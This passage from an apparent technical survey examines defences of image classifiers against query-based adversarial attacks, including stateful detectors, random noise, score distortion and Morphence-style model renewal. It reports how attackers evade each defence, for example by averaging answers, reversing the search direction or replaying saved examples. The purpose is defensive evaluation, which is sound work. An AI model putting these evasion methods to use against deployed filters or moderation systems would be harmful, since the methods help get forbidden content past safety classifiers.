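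Hooda's experiments are more informative about real detectors. With both Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and larger noise worsened this trade-off. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the typical noise exceeded 0.01. But the group also found that larger noise hurts the attacker, because it makes slopes estimated from the noisy queries, as in NES, less useful.

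Even a low false alarm rate can affect many people. Li's group reports that Facebook's moderation systems processed an average of 300 million images a day. At that volume, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean wrongly refusing 300,000 a day. The rate may also rise as the store grows, because each new picture has more chances to match an old one. Suppose two unrelated pictures match only once in a billion pairs. With 10,000 pictures in the store, a new one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, but with 300 million the chance is about 26%. An operator therefore needs to measure false alarms with a store of realistic size.

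### Attackers who adjust to the detector

A refusal gives the attacker information about what the detector counts as similar. Feng and colleagues found that adapting attacks to use this information raised their success rate against recent stateful detectors, including Blacklight and PIHA, from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Chen and colleagues had considered a similar problem with closing accounts. They estimated that each closed account would give an attacker about 5.6 bits of information, and that the attacker would probably need thousands of accounts to learn enough. They also suggested delaying each closure so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. Blacklight refuses a query immediately and lets the sender continue, so an attacker can get the same kind of information much more cheaply. An operator who refuses queries doesn't have to depend on the price of accounts, but gives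 attackers more opportunity to study the detector.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports more mixed results for adapted attacks on Blacklight. The tests used 20 pictures from each dataset and allowed 50,000 queries per picture. On ImageNet, the adapted HopSkipJump succeeded for 35% of the pictures and the adapted Boundary Attack for 55%. Neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. The query limit may explain part of the difference from the earlier result, since successful Boundary Attacks took 41,073 queries on average. Successful HopSkipJump attacks took 23,075, about the same as without a defence.

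Newer attacks may escape even without such a study of the detector. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their DPAttack runs.

One response is to judge a whole series of queries instead of looking for a single close match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links queries in a graph and uses statistics and a neural network to look for attack patterns. It reports better protection and efficiency than Blacklight and PIHA. However, an attack can last a long time, and the operator can't keep every past query in memory.

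### Similar pictures from honest users

A security camera sends a long series of nearly identical pictures, and a detector that relies only on similarity may flag them as an attack. Lee and colleagues try to distinguish harmless series like this from attacks by also using soft labels, the confidence scores that the classifier gives to each class. The operator can see these scores even if the service returns only a label.

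When a camera watches the same scene, the scores may vary from picture to picture, but Lee's group expects the variation to have no pattern over time. In an attack, the scores tend to shift as the search makes progress. The detector works in two phases:

1. Group similar queries, using fingerprints like Blacklight's but with wider bins and some random rounding to make them harder to study.
2. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, take the class that the classifier gave to the first one and list that class's score for every query in order. Apply the Ljung–Box test, a statistical test of whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. If the correlation is too strong to put down to chance, flag the group as an attack.

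Because the second phase removes many false alarms, the first can use a looser definition of similarity. The group tested the detector on 100 sequences of each of four types, each 50 queries long. They compared it with Blacklight at its default settings and with a version they had tuned for overall accuracy. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

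| Sequences | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Default Blacklight flagged nearly every camera sequence as an attack. A tuned version avoided these false alarms but missed about half of the attacks. The two-phase detector made no mistakes in this test. In a harder test that mixed attack queries with thousands of legitimate ones, its average false positive rate on ImageNet was 6%, compared with 42% for default Blacklight. Lee's group attributes some of these false positives to pictures with similar backgrounds.

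The improvement makes detection slower. In the mixed test, the new detector took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50, and DPAttack needed 39, so many of these attacks could finish before they are detected. Some honest sequences may also have a pattern over time that the detector could mistake for an attack. A camera that records a street at dusk sends steadily darker pictures, and the classifier's scores might shift with the light. The camera stills in the test did not cause this problem, but an operator with outdoor cameras would need to check.

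Looking at the scores wouldn't solve the newsletter problem either. On a social network, thousands of people may upload the same popular picture, and Blacklight would refuse every copy after the first until it cleared its store of past queries. The operator could refuse only near-copies and answer exact copies, which don't help an attacker's search. But attackers could then reuse a picture that had already fooled the classifier.

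### Storage and privacy

Storing a description of each query instead of the picture takes little space. Chen and colleagues store 512 bytes per query. A customer who used Google's full allowance of 1,800 requests a minute would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would have cost Google about 14 cents a month to store. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million of them take up 1.6 gigabytes, and a service receiving 300 million images a day would add 480 gigabytes daily. Lee's detector used only about 25 megabytes in its tests because it limits how many groups it tracks and drops old queries.

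Keeping queries for longer makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by waiting until old queries are deleted, but it also increases the risk to users' privacy, since many people send pictures they would not want a company to keep. Storing only a short description of each picture, such as a perceptual hash, reveals less but may still reveal something. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) demonstrates attacks that recover information about images from several widely used perceptual hashes, including PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ. It does not test PIHA, but operators should treat any perceptual hash they store as sensitive.

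Blacklight's hashes should be harder to reverse, because a thief would also need the secret string. Someone who had both the string and the store could still compute a particular picture's fingerprint and check whether anyone had submitted it. The store doesn't have to record who sent each query, which helps a service that offers anonymous access. Li's group suggests changing the secret string whenever the operator clears the store. Old fingerprints would then not help recognize new queries, so a forbidden picture that had passed once could pass again after the change.

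## Giving random answers

Limits, fees and stored queries leave the classifier's answers unchanged, but an operator can also make the answers less reliable by adding a little randomness. This hides the small differences between answers that most searches depend on, and the operator doesn't have to store anything or work out which accounts belong together.

A classifier that draws new randomness for each query still has the same odds of giving a particular answer each time it sees the same input. If a filter has a 5% chance of passing a certain message today, and nobody retrains or replaces it, the chance will still be 5% tomorrow. The same is true when the operator picks models at random for each answer, as Yang and Chen (2018) do for spam and intrusion detection in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*.

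### A fixed target with fixed odds

Goodfellow therefore counts a randomised classifier as a fixed target. Suppose that, for some input, another label is more likely than the true one. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the classifier returns the true label less than half the time. An attacker who keeps sending that input gets errors on more than half of the queries, however accurate the classifier is on other inputs.

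The randomness does make such an input harder to recognize, because a single wrong answer may be luck. The attacker has to send each promising input several times and decide when to stop looking for a better one, but this doesn't take many queries. If the attacker sends each candidate five times and keeps those that produce at least three errors, an input with a 55% error rate passes 59% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate passes about once in 900 tests.

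An attacker who needs a specific wrong label has a weaker guarantee. With ten possible labels, the classifier may return the most likely one only slightly more than a tenth of the time.

Randomness can also make a classifier wrong on inputs it would otherwise get right. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) mention a filter that deliberately gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. A spammer could get any message past this filter by sending an average of five identical copies, and the filter would block a fifth of legitimate mail.

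### When one success is enough

An input that succeeds 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 50 tries with probability

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If a platform checks a picture only when someone uploads it, the attacker needs just one success to put it online. The attacker can expect about 19 flagged uploads first, which would take three accounts on a platform that closes each one at its seventh violation. The same odds help an attacker much less at the guarded door, where the first failure may end in arrest.

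If the platform checks a picture again each time somebody shares it, the picture has to pass every check. With fresh randomness each time, a picture with a 60% chance of passing one check has only a 0.6% chance of passing ten in a row. This helps the operator, since a fixed classifier that passed the picture once would pass it all ten times. A bulk spammer needs many copies to get through, but not all of them. With a 5% chance per copy, a million copies put about 50,000 messages in inboxes, and the income from those may or may not cover the cost of sending the million.

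Researchers don't always count a single success, even though some attackers need only one. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) count an attack as successful only if the input fools the classifier on average over its random answers, so a picture that fools it on two tries out of five counts as a failure.

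### Fresh noise or fixed noise

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues measured what an attacker gains just by resending the same input (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). They call this gain the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

One experiment tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. The experimenters classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and shuffled the results into groups. They treated each group's most common label as one answer from the defence and calculated how often these answers were wrong. For comparison, they made a deterministic version that uses the same noise patterns for every query.

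The deterministic version's accuracy did not depend on the number of attempts. The randomised version was counted as correct on a picture only if it gave the correct label on every attempt, and its accuracy by this measure fell as the number of attempts increased. It was less accurate than the deterministic version at every group size tested, including the 100 copies that the defence's designers used.

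But fixing the noise has a drawback. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 forbidden pictures, each with a 5% chance of passing under randomly drawn noise. The operator can draw new noise for every query or draw it once and keep it.

| | New noise for every query | Noise drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that pass at least once in 50 tries each | about 923 | about 50 |
| Passes in 10,000 uploads of a picture that has already passed | about 500 | 10,000 |

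An attacker with only one picture to upload does much better against fresh noise, but one who can use any of the thousand does better against fixed noise, because finding a picture that passes takes about 20 tries and that picture then passes every time. A random classifier is more vulnerable only on average over many inputs, and only to attackers who need one success per input, although Lucas and colleagues argue that it is always more vulnerable.

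If the operator fixes the noise separately for each exact picture, an attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by one brightness step. Using the same noise for every picture avoids this.

The group also checked whether fixed noise weakens defences against white-box attacks. Smoothing was as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise once it used about five copies per answer. A defence that adds noise and then cleans up the picture with an energy-based model gave nearly identical results with both. DiffPure, which cleans up pictures with an image-generating model, labelled 88% of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and using three removed the difference. An attacker who resends a picture to a system with three patterns gets at most three different answers, so a 5% chance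 of success per pattern adds up to 14%, not 92%.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and, where it is used, testing a deterministic counterpart as well. If the counterpart is just as robust, the randomness was not what protected the model. If it is easier to break, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness from the testers. This is sound advice for evaluating a defence, but deploying a deterministic version of randomised smoothing can forfeit its mathematical guarantee, which does not hold if the attacker knows the noise.

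Their advice concerns defences against white-box attacks. They accept earlier findings that randomness makes query-based black-box attacks harder, which is the main argument for using randomness.

### Noise against a search

Suppose an attacker running a score-based search changes one square of a picture, which lowers the correct label's lead by 0.01. If the operator's noise shifts each reported lead by about 0.02, the attacker will misjudge the direction of the change 36% of the time.

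The attacker can send each picture several times and average the answers. Random errors partly cancel, so the noise in an average of n answers is

noise in one answer / √n

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many queries, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. In this example, 32 answers for each of the two pictures would cut the share of wrong judgements to about 2%, but would take 64 queries instead of two. The attacker can also test a bigger change: if it lowered the lead by 0.02, eight answers per picture would give the same error rate.

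In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Qin, Fan and colleagues add bell-curve noise to every incoming picture before classifying it. Their analysis shows that the protection depends on the ratio of this noise to the size of the attacker's test changes. They let the attacker choose from several step sizes and base each answer on one query or the average of five or ten, whichever worked best. The table shows how often attacks on ResNet-50 failed when changes were limited to 0.05 of the brightness range and queries to a standard 10,000.

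| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | NES failures | Bandits failures | Square Attack failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Random noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Both, with stronger noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowers accuracy by about two percentage points and stops half of the Bandits attacks, but Square Attack still succeeds on nine in ten photographs. An adversarially trained model tolerates more noise, so combining the two protects better than either alone, though it also mislabels many more ordinary photographs.

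In a separate test, Qin's group measured the effect of averaging without increasing the number of queries. Averaging ten answers per picture cut Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%. NES did slightly worse with averaging. Its failure rate rose from 76.2% to 78.1%, and ten times as many queries only lowered it to 69.1%. The test changes NES made in this experiment were a twentieth the size of the operator's noise, so averaging the noise down to the same size would have taken about 400 answers per picture. NES also already averages over many random patterns, so querying a new pattern usually helps more than repeating a query.

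Attacks on a classifier that adds random noise succeed more often when the attacker makes larger test changes, up to a point. On CIFAR-10, almost no NES attacks failed when the changes were as large as the operator's noise (0.01). An evaluation that keeps the attacker's usual tiny changes can therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is. Changes that are too large make the attacker's slope estimates inaccurate. On ImageNet, raising them from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

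Nguyen and colleagues add the noise inside the network, between its layers. This usually protected better than adding noise to the image, for the same loss of accuracy on unattacked images. On ImageNet, Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced the accuracy of an undefended VGG19 network from 74.2% to zero. Under the same attack, accuracy was 17.8% with noise in the image and 22.2% with noise inside the network. Each defence lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about three points.

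Averaging again removed much of the protection. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with internal noise kept 54.5% accuracy against 1,000 queries of Square Attack. When the attacker averaged ten answers per picture within the same limit of 1,000 queries, accuracy fell to 37.3%, and with 10,000 queries it fell to 21.1%.

Research on model copying contains the same disagreement about averaging. According to *ADS-C* (2026), attackers can undo any per-query randomness by repeating queries. *CREDIT* (2026) in effect counters that repeats use up a fixed budget, leaving fewer distinct queries to learn from. Both are right, and which point matters more depends largely on the attacker's query budget. Noise that forces an attacker to make 30 times as many queries is little use if queries are unlimited, but at VirusTotal's free rate it could turn a one-day search into a month-long one.

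### False labels

Random answers are particularly damaging to bisection because each step relies on every earlier answer. If 5% of labels are false, a ten-query bisection has a 40% chance of receiving at least one false label. Querying each point three times and taking the majority label reduces the chance of an error to 7%, but takes 30 queries.

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapted HopSkipJump to noisy labels more efficiently. Its bisection keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary, chooses the query whose answer is expected to be most informative, and updates the probabilities after each answer. A false answer shifts the probabilities a little instead of permanently sending the search into the wrong half. The attack also estimates how noisy the answers are and sends enough queries to compensate. The table shows the median perturbation size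 on handwritten digits, where smaller is better for the attacker.

| Labels changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

At 5%, PopSkipJump used about a third more queries than plain HopSkipJump and fewer than half as many as the majority version.

The attacker needs relatively few extra queries because false labels weaken the signal only slightly. With two labels and a share ε of false answers, each answer carries on average (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε of the signal of a true one. Estimating a direction equally well near the boundary then takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many queries, or 1.6 times as many when 10% of answers are false. To make this part of the attack four times as long, an operator would have to answer a quarter of all queries falsely, including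 those from honest users.

Adding noise to the picture is less wasteful, because it changes labels mostly near the boundary, where attackers search and few ordinary users' pictures lie. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested defences of this kind, including random cropping, and concluded that they add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. That conclusion assumes the attacker can make many queries, since an attack could take a million at the highest noise levels.

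### Altering the scores

An operator can also distort the scores without changing the label, so accuracy is unaffected. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the scores by a random factor for each query. Other defences distort them by a fixed rule, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

One such rule, called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes the correct label's lead appear to grow when an attack shrinks it. The rule divides the possible leads into intervals and reverses the order within each one. In an interval from 0 to 6, for example, it reports a true lead of 5 as 1 and a true lead of 4 as 2. An attacker who tries to shrink the reported lead therefore increases the real one.

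*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes an easy way for an attacker to get around this. When the search stops making progress, the attacker starts trying to raise the reported lead, and switches back if that stalls too. On a network called RegNet-Y, this tactic reduced accuracy under Square Attack from 79.9% to 17.5%. A second version of AAA, designed to prevent this, has both rising and falling stretches, but the same tactic reduced its accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

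Fu's group designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers in both directions. It cuts each interval into narrow bands and alternates between two rules. With the group's settings, a true lead L between 0 and 6 appears as

1.8 + 0.7L in half of the bands, and 1.8 − 0.3L in the others

A true lead of 5 appears as 0.3, 4.9 as 5.23 and 4.7 as 0.39. An attacker trying to lower the lead from 5 would therefore reject moves to 4.9 or 4.7, because both appear to raise it. Trying to raise the reported lead instead doesn't help for long, because the next small step may land in a band with the other rule.

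Fu and colleagues considered choosing between the two rules at random but rejected this because an attacker could resend a picture until two different scores appeared, then take the higher one and know which rule had produced it. They calculated that this would take five queries on average when both rules are equally likely, but it should be three, because the first score takes one query and getting a different one takes two more on average.

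They tested several versions of Square Attack on WideResNet-50, with 2,500 queries per photograph. One version reverses direction as described above. Another, based on simulated annealing, sometimes accepts changes that appear to make the attack worse, to escape local optima. The table shows accuracy on photographs that the undefended network had labelled correctly.

| Defence | Standard attack | Reversing attack | Simulated annealing |
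|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Random noise of 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA, first version | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, second version | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, but the attack that produced this figure is weak, leaving 58.1% of photographs correctly labelled even on the undefended network. A better attack designed for this defence might lower the accuracy much further.

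*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that calculates the distortion separately for each picture. It uses the network's gradients to find altered probabilities whose gradient points as far as possible from the direction the attacker needs, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change. The paper reports better protection than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Unlike Dashed Line Defense, the defence requires access to the inside of the model.

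These defences make the scores less useful to honest customers. If a service converts its scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function, a lead of 5 over the runner-up means that the top label is about 150 times as likely. Dashed Line Defense can reduce the reported lead to 0.3, which makes the top label 1.35 times as likely. A customer who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer would then send many clear ones too.

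The attacker can also ignore the scores. Fu's group acknowledges that Dashed Line Defense has no effect on label-only attacks, and Nguyen's group found the same for AAA. Nguyen's group also found that RayS, which needs only labels, was more effective than the score-based attacks they tried, even against defended networks. Altering the scores therefore can't protect a classifier better than withholding them.

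## Replacing the models after a set number of queries

Replacing the models limits how long the results of an attacker's search stay useful. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes a system that does this automatically. The system deploys a pool of models, one of which supplies each answer. After a total of Q_max queries from all users, it replaces the pool with a new one from a stock prepared in advance.

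Amich and Eshete also considered refusing to answer suspicious users. They decided against it because an operator can rarely tell from queries alone whether a user means harm, so a cautious operator would turn away many honest people. Replacing the pool of models treats all users alike but requires constant retraining.

### Building a pool

Morphence derives all n models in a pool from one accurate network, the base model, which does not itself answer queries. Each model starts as a copy:

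1. Add random noise to every weight of the copy. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large.
2. Retrain the copy on its own version of the training images, altered by, for example, shifting or rotating them. If its accuracy remains too far below the base model's, start again with less noise.
3. Train p of the n copies further on adversarial examples mixed with ordinary images. If this costs a copy too much accuracy on ordinary images, retrain it on those until it recovers.

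A single number λ sets the amount of noise. It equals the average size of the change to a weight, and the chance that a given weight changes by more than t is

P(|change| > t) = e^(−t/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the value used for handwritten digits, about 5% of the weights change by more than 0.3. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still can't rebuild the pool without the random values. More noise generally makes the models differ more, but too much damages a copy so badly that retraining can't fix it. No formula gives the limit, so Amich and Eshete raised λ until retraining failed.

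Each copy is retrained on its own version of the images, because retraining them all on the same images would pull them back towards the base model. Using separate versions modestly reduces how often an attack on one model also fools another. In pools of four models without adversarial training, 84% of the SPSA examples that fooled one CIFAR-10 model also fooled another when both were retrained on the same images, compared with 78% when each had its own version. For digits, the share fell from 52% to 40%.

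Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so the pool keeps some models trained without it to limit the loss. Mixing the two kinds also makes the models less alike. In the pools of four, adversarial examples transferred least between models when two of the models for digits, or three for CIFAR-10, had adversarial training. They transferred more when all four had it.

To answer a query, Morphence runs all n models and returns the label from the most confident one. If one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.7, Morphence returns "cat". The plain models are supposed to be more confident on ordinary images and the adversarially trained ones on perturbed images.

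### One fixed classifier at a time

As Amich and Eshete define the system, the pool is one large fixed classifier until the next renewal. All the randomness enters while the pool is being built, so the same picture produces the same n confidence levels, the same model wins, and the label is the same. Amich and Eshete argue that the random noise denies attackers a stable target that gives the same answer to a repeated query, but this is true only after a renewal.

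An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how many models there are or which one answered. Bisection works as usual because the combined system has a fixed decision boundary. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* confirms this for malware detectors. Morphence's answers did not vary until the query budget ran out, and examples that had fooled it kept fooling it on every repeat, as with a single static model. In those tests, Morphence resisted searches slightly better than the other moving target defences, especially when the attacker had few queries. But most of the defences failed within far fewer queries than a typical renewal budget allows.

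Choosing the most confident model also creates a weakness. An attacker who makes one of ten models confidently wrong can make the system return the wrong label, even if the other nine are right but less confident. Under a majority vote, the attacker would have to fool several models at once.

### How often the pool can change

A lower Q_max gives attackers less time, but the operator must not run out of pools. Let K be the number of finished pools in stock, T_q the time the service takes to answer one query, and T_n the time it takes to build a pool. A service that is always busy gets through Q_max queries in Q_max × T_q seconds, so the stock lasts K times as long. It has to last until the next pool is ready:

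K × Q_max × T_q > T_n

Amich and Eshete therefore recommend setting Q_max to T_n/(K × T_q), rounded up. Suppose that building a pool takes an hour, a query takes 0.01 seconds and five pools are waiting. Then

Q_max = 3,600/(5 × 0.01) = 72,000

and each pool lasts 12 minutes.

The operator can't sustain this rate with one builder, because the service uses five pools an hour and the builder finishes only one. After the first hour, the last of the five goes into service just as the first new pool arrives. Both are used up 24 minutes later, and the next won't be ready for another 36 minutes. The formula allows for this by raising Q_max as the stock shrinks, to 360,000 when only one pool is left.

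No schedule can do better in the long run. Over a long time t, a busy service answers t/T_q queries while one builder finishes t/T_n pools, so the average number of queries per pool approaches

(t/T_q)/(t/T_n) = T_n/T_q = 360,000

The initial stock only delays this. After a week, it would have lowered the average only to about 350,000. To replace the pool every 1,000 queries, the operator would need 360 pools under construction at all times.

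An operator could also deploy the ten models one at a time, since together they act as one fixed classifier. If each takes equally long to build, a single model would need to stay in use for only 36,000 queries on average. The operator would lose any accuracy and robustness gained by combining the models. Amich and Eshete did not test this approach.

An hour is a plausible building time, though perhaps a short one. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) timed how long one graphics processor took to build Morphence-style pools of small networks that forecast weather and electricity use. A pool took between 9.5 and 159 minutes, or 6 to 91 times as long as training one undefended network. Most of the time went into adversarial training, which took four to five times as long with ten-step attacks as with one-step attacks. At 0.01 seconds per query, these times correspond to averages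 of 57,000 to 956,000 queries per pool. Morphence's developers, who published its code on GitHub under the name um-dsp, warn that building the adversarially trained models could take several hours.

A large service also answers many queries at once, which makes the effective T_q much shorter. Facebook's moderation systems once handled 300 million images a day, and at that rate 12.5 million queries would arrive in the hour it takes to build one pool.

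For comparison, HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries to reach the stricter of its two targets on ResNet-50. An attacker who had the service to themselves could complete about 20 such attacks within a budget of 72,000 and about 100 within 360,000. But Q_max counts everyone's queries, so on a busy service the attacker gets only a share:

| Attacker's share of all queries | Queries per pool, Q_max = 72,000 | Queries per pool, Q_max = 360,000 |
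|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72,000 | 360,000 |
| 10% | 7,200 | 36,000 |
| 1% | 720 | 3,600 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 360 |

With a budget of 360,000 queries, an attacker who sends 1% of them gets 3,600, just enough for HopSkipJump. One who sends 0.1% gets 360, enough for RayS, which has a median of 328. DPAttack's median of 39 fits within every entry in the table. These counts come from undefended networks, and the adversarially trained models in a pool might raise them. Even so, replacing the models at this rate interrupts only long attacks by people who send a small share of the traffic.

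If a service receives few queries, a budget counted only in queries can leave a pool in place for too long. At 5,000 queries a day, a budget of 360,000 would last 72 days. An operator who instead deployed each new pool as soon as it was ready, once an hour, would replace each pool after about 208 queries. The malware tests also led to the advice that replacement should not depend on user activity alone, since attackers are users and can plan around a budget once they discover it.

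Storage is a smaller problem, though ten active models and five waiting pools of ten add up to 60 networks. In *Moving Target Defense with Quantized Morphence*, Dhamala (2025) rebuilt the system for digits and small photographs and extended it to forecasting, storing weights in 8 or 16 bits to save memory. The models remained accurate and were considerably more robust than they were without the defence.

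### Tests on digits and small photographs

Amich and Eshete tested Morphence with pools of ten models on 5,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared it with the undefended base model and with a single adversarially trained network. They built five pools beforehand and set Q_max at 1,000, so each pool classified 1,000 of the images. Five models in each MNIST pool were adversarially trained, as were eight or nine in each CIFAR-10 pool.

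The attacks could change each brightness value by up to 0.3, six times the limit in many of the tests described earlier. SPSA estimates slopes from queries to the deployed system. FGSM is the one-step attack used on the 3s and 7s, and C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Both need a model whose parameters the attacker can see. The attacker used the base model in one version of the test and a substitute trained on the target's answers in the other. The first table gives the percentage of MNIST digits labelled correctly.

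| Attack on MNIST | Morphence | One adversarially trained network | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.04 | 97.17 | 99.72 |
| SPSA | 97.77 | 59.43 | 29.04 |
| FGSM, parameters known | 71.43 | 42.38 | 9.98 |
| C&W, parameters known | 97.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, substitute | 74.06 | 72.75 | 40.33 |
| C&W, substitute | 98.82 | 98.63 | 97.04 |

The second gives the same percentages for CIFAR-10, where the ranges for Morphence cover the pools with eight and with nine adversarially trained models.

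| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Morphence | One adversarially trained network | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.65–84.64 | 75.37 | 83.63 |
| SPSA | 60.85–62.83 | 59.08 | 38.96 |
| FGSM, parameters known | 36.44–38.78 | 36.62 | 19.98 |
| C&W, parameters known | 40.91–44.50 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| FGSM, substitute | 39.75–40.81 | 39.26 | 16.95 |
| C&W, substitute | 55.03–58.12 | 54.72 | 51.36 |

Morphence did best on ordinary images, where its accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the undefended model's. Adversarially training a single network lowered accuracy by more than eight points on CIFAR-10. Under the SPSA attack, Morphence was also much more accurate than the adversarially trained network on digits, but only two to four points more accurate on CIFAR-10.

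The SPSA attack was weak, however. It left the undefended CIFAR-10 network correct on 39% of images, although an attack allowed to change images this much should fool an undefended network nearly every time. In the random noise tests described earlier, NES and Square Attack never failed against an undefended ResNet-50, even though they were allowed only a sixth as much change. The SPSA attack's settings help explain the difference, since ten steps with a learning rate of 0.01 would typically change a brightness value by no more than about 0.1 in total.

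The SPSA result also doesn't show whether renewal can interrupt a search, because Amich and Eshete counted only test images towards Q_max, not the attack's own queries. They set SPSA to 128 samples per step. In Torchattacks, a public library of attack programs, this setting is the number of samples used for each slope estimate. Ten steps therefore take at least 1,280 queries per image, or 2,560 if each sample is a pair of pictures. If those queries had counted, the operator would have replaced the pool before the attack on the first image finished. At one renewal per 1,000 images, each pool could receive more than a million queries, so the 97.77% on digits mostly reflects how well a fixed pool resists this attack.

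The results for known parameters overstate Morphence's robustness more. Amich and Eshete call these attacks "white-box", but they gave the attacker the parameters of the base model, not those of the ten models in service, so Morphence faced examples made for a different model. The undefended network is the base model, so it faced a direct attack. The adversarially trained network apparently did too, since C&W examples made on another network would be very unlikely to have fooled it every time.

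C&W examples are particularly fragile because they lie just across the decision boundary of the model they were made on, and another model's boundary may run slightly further out. In the last row of the MNIST table, for example, the undefended digit network correctly classified 97.04% of the examples made on a substitute, nearly the same as Morphence's 97.75% on examples made on the base model. Against examples made on substitutes, Morphence outperformed adversarial training by only 0.2 to 3.4 points across both attacks and both sets of images.

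A further experiment supports the same conclusion. A pool of four models labelled about 91% of digits altered by the C&W attack correctly, even without adversarial training. Simply serving a different model from the one the attacker studied would have much the same effect, though Amich and Eshete credit the moving target. This protects an operator who keeps the deployed parameters secret. If the parameters leak, a fair test would have to attack the ten models and the rule for choosing among them, which neither paper on Morphence does.

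### Old successes against new pools

The best direct evidence on renewal is a replay experiment by Amich and Eshete. They ran SPSA against the first pool only, then sent the examples that fooled it to the other four pools. On average, about 87% of these digits failed against the later pools. Only about 21% of the CIFAR-10 images failed, so an attacker could have reused most of them.

The figure for digits is based on few examples, since SPSA fooled Morphence on only about 13 to 22 of every thousand images. The CIFAR-10 figure is more reliable because the attack succeeded on at least 200 per thousand.

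An attacker who has saved several examples can also try them all after a renewal. If each saved digit independently has a 13% chance of fooling the new pool, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75%

For CIFAR-10, about eight of the ten should still work. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because some inputs are hard for every model built from the same base.

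Because of that shared origin, the pools also don't drift further from the first one over time. Each starts again from the same base model and training images, with new noise and new transformations. The fifth pool is as closely related to the first as the second is, so there is no reason to expect an old example to become less useful with each renewal. An example that has worked against several pools will probably work against the next.

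Renewal would do very little against the test set attack, even if each renewal made all the attacker's earlier errors useless. The more accurate version of Morphence mislabels 15.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the attacker finds a new error after six or seven tries on average. If the attacker sent all the queries and the models were renewed every 1,000 queries, the error rate would be 99.4% by the exact formula given earlier. For digits, where Morphence mislabels only 0.96%, the error rate would still be about 90%, and holding it to 5% would require a new pool roughly every nine queries.

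### Sorting the inputs first

Amich and colleagues tested the original Morphence against PGD, a stronger attack that repeats FGSM in many small steps. On CIFAR-10, Morphence classified only about 10% of the images correctly, fewer than the single adversarially trained network. Eight or nine of its ten models had adversarial training, but for nearly all the PGD images Morphence took its answer from the one or two that did not. It uses the most confident model's prediction, and those models were highly confident in their wrong predictions.

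Morphence-2.0 therefore decides which kind of model should answer before it compares confidence levels:

1. A separate network, trained on the ordinary training images without their labels, turns the query into a list of features.
2. The system measures how far these features lie from those of the training images, allowing for the fact that some features naturally vary more than others.
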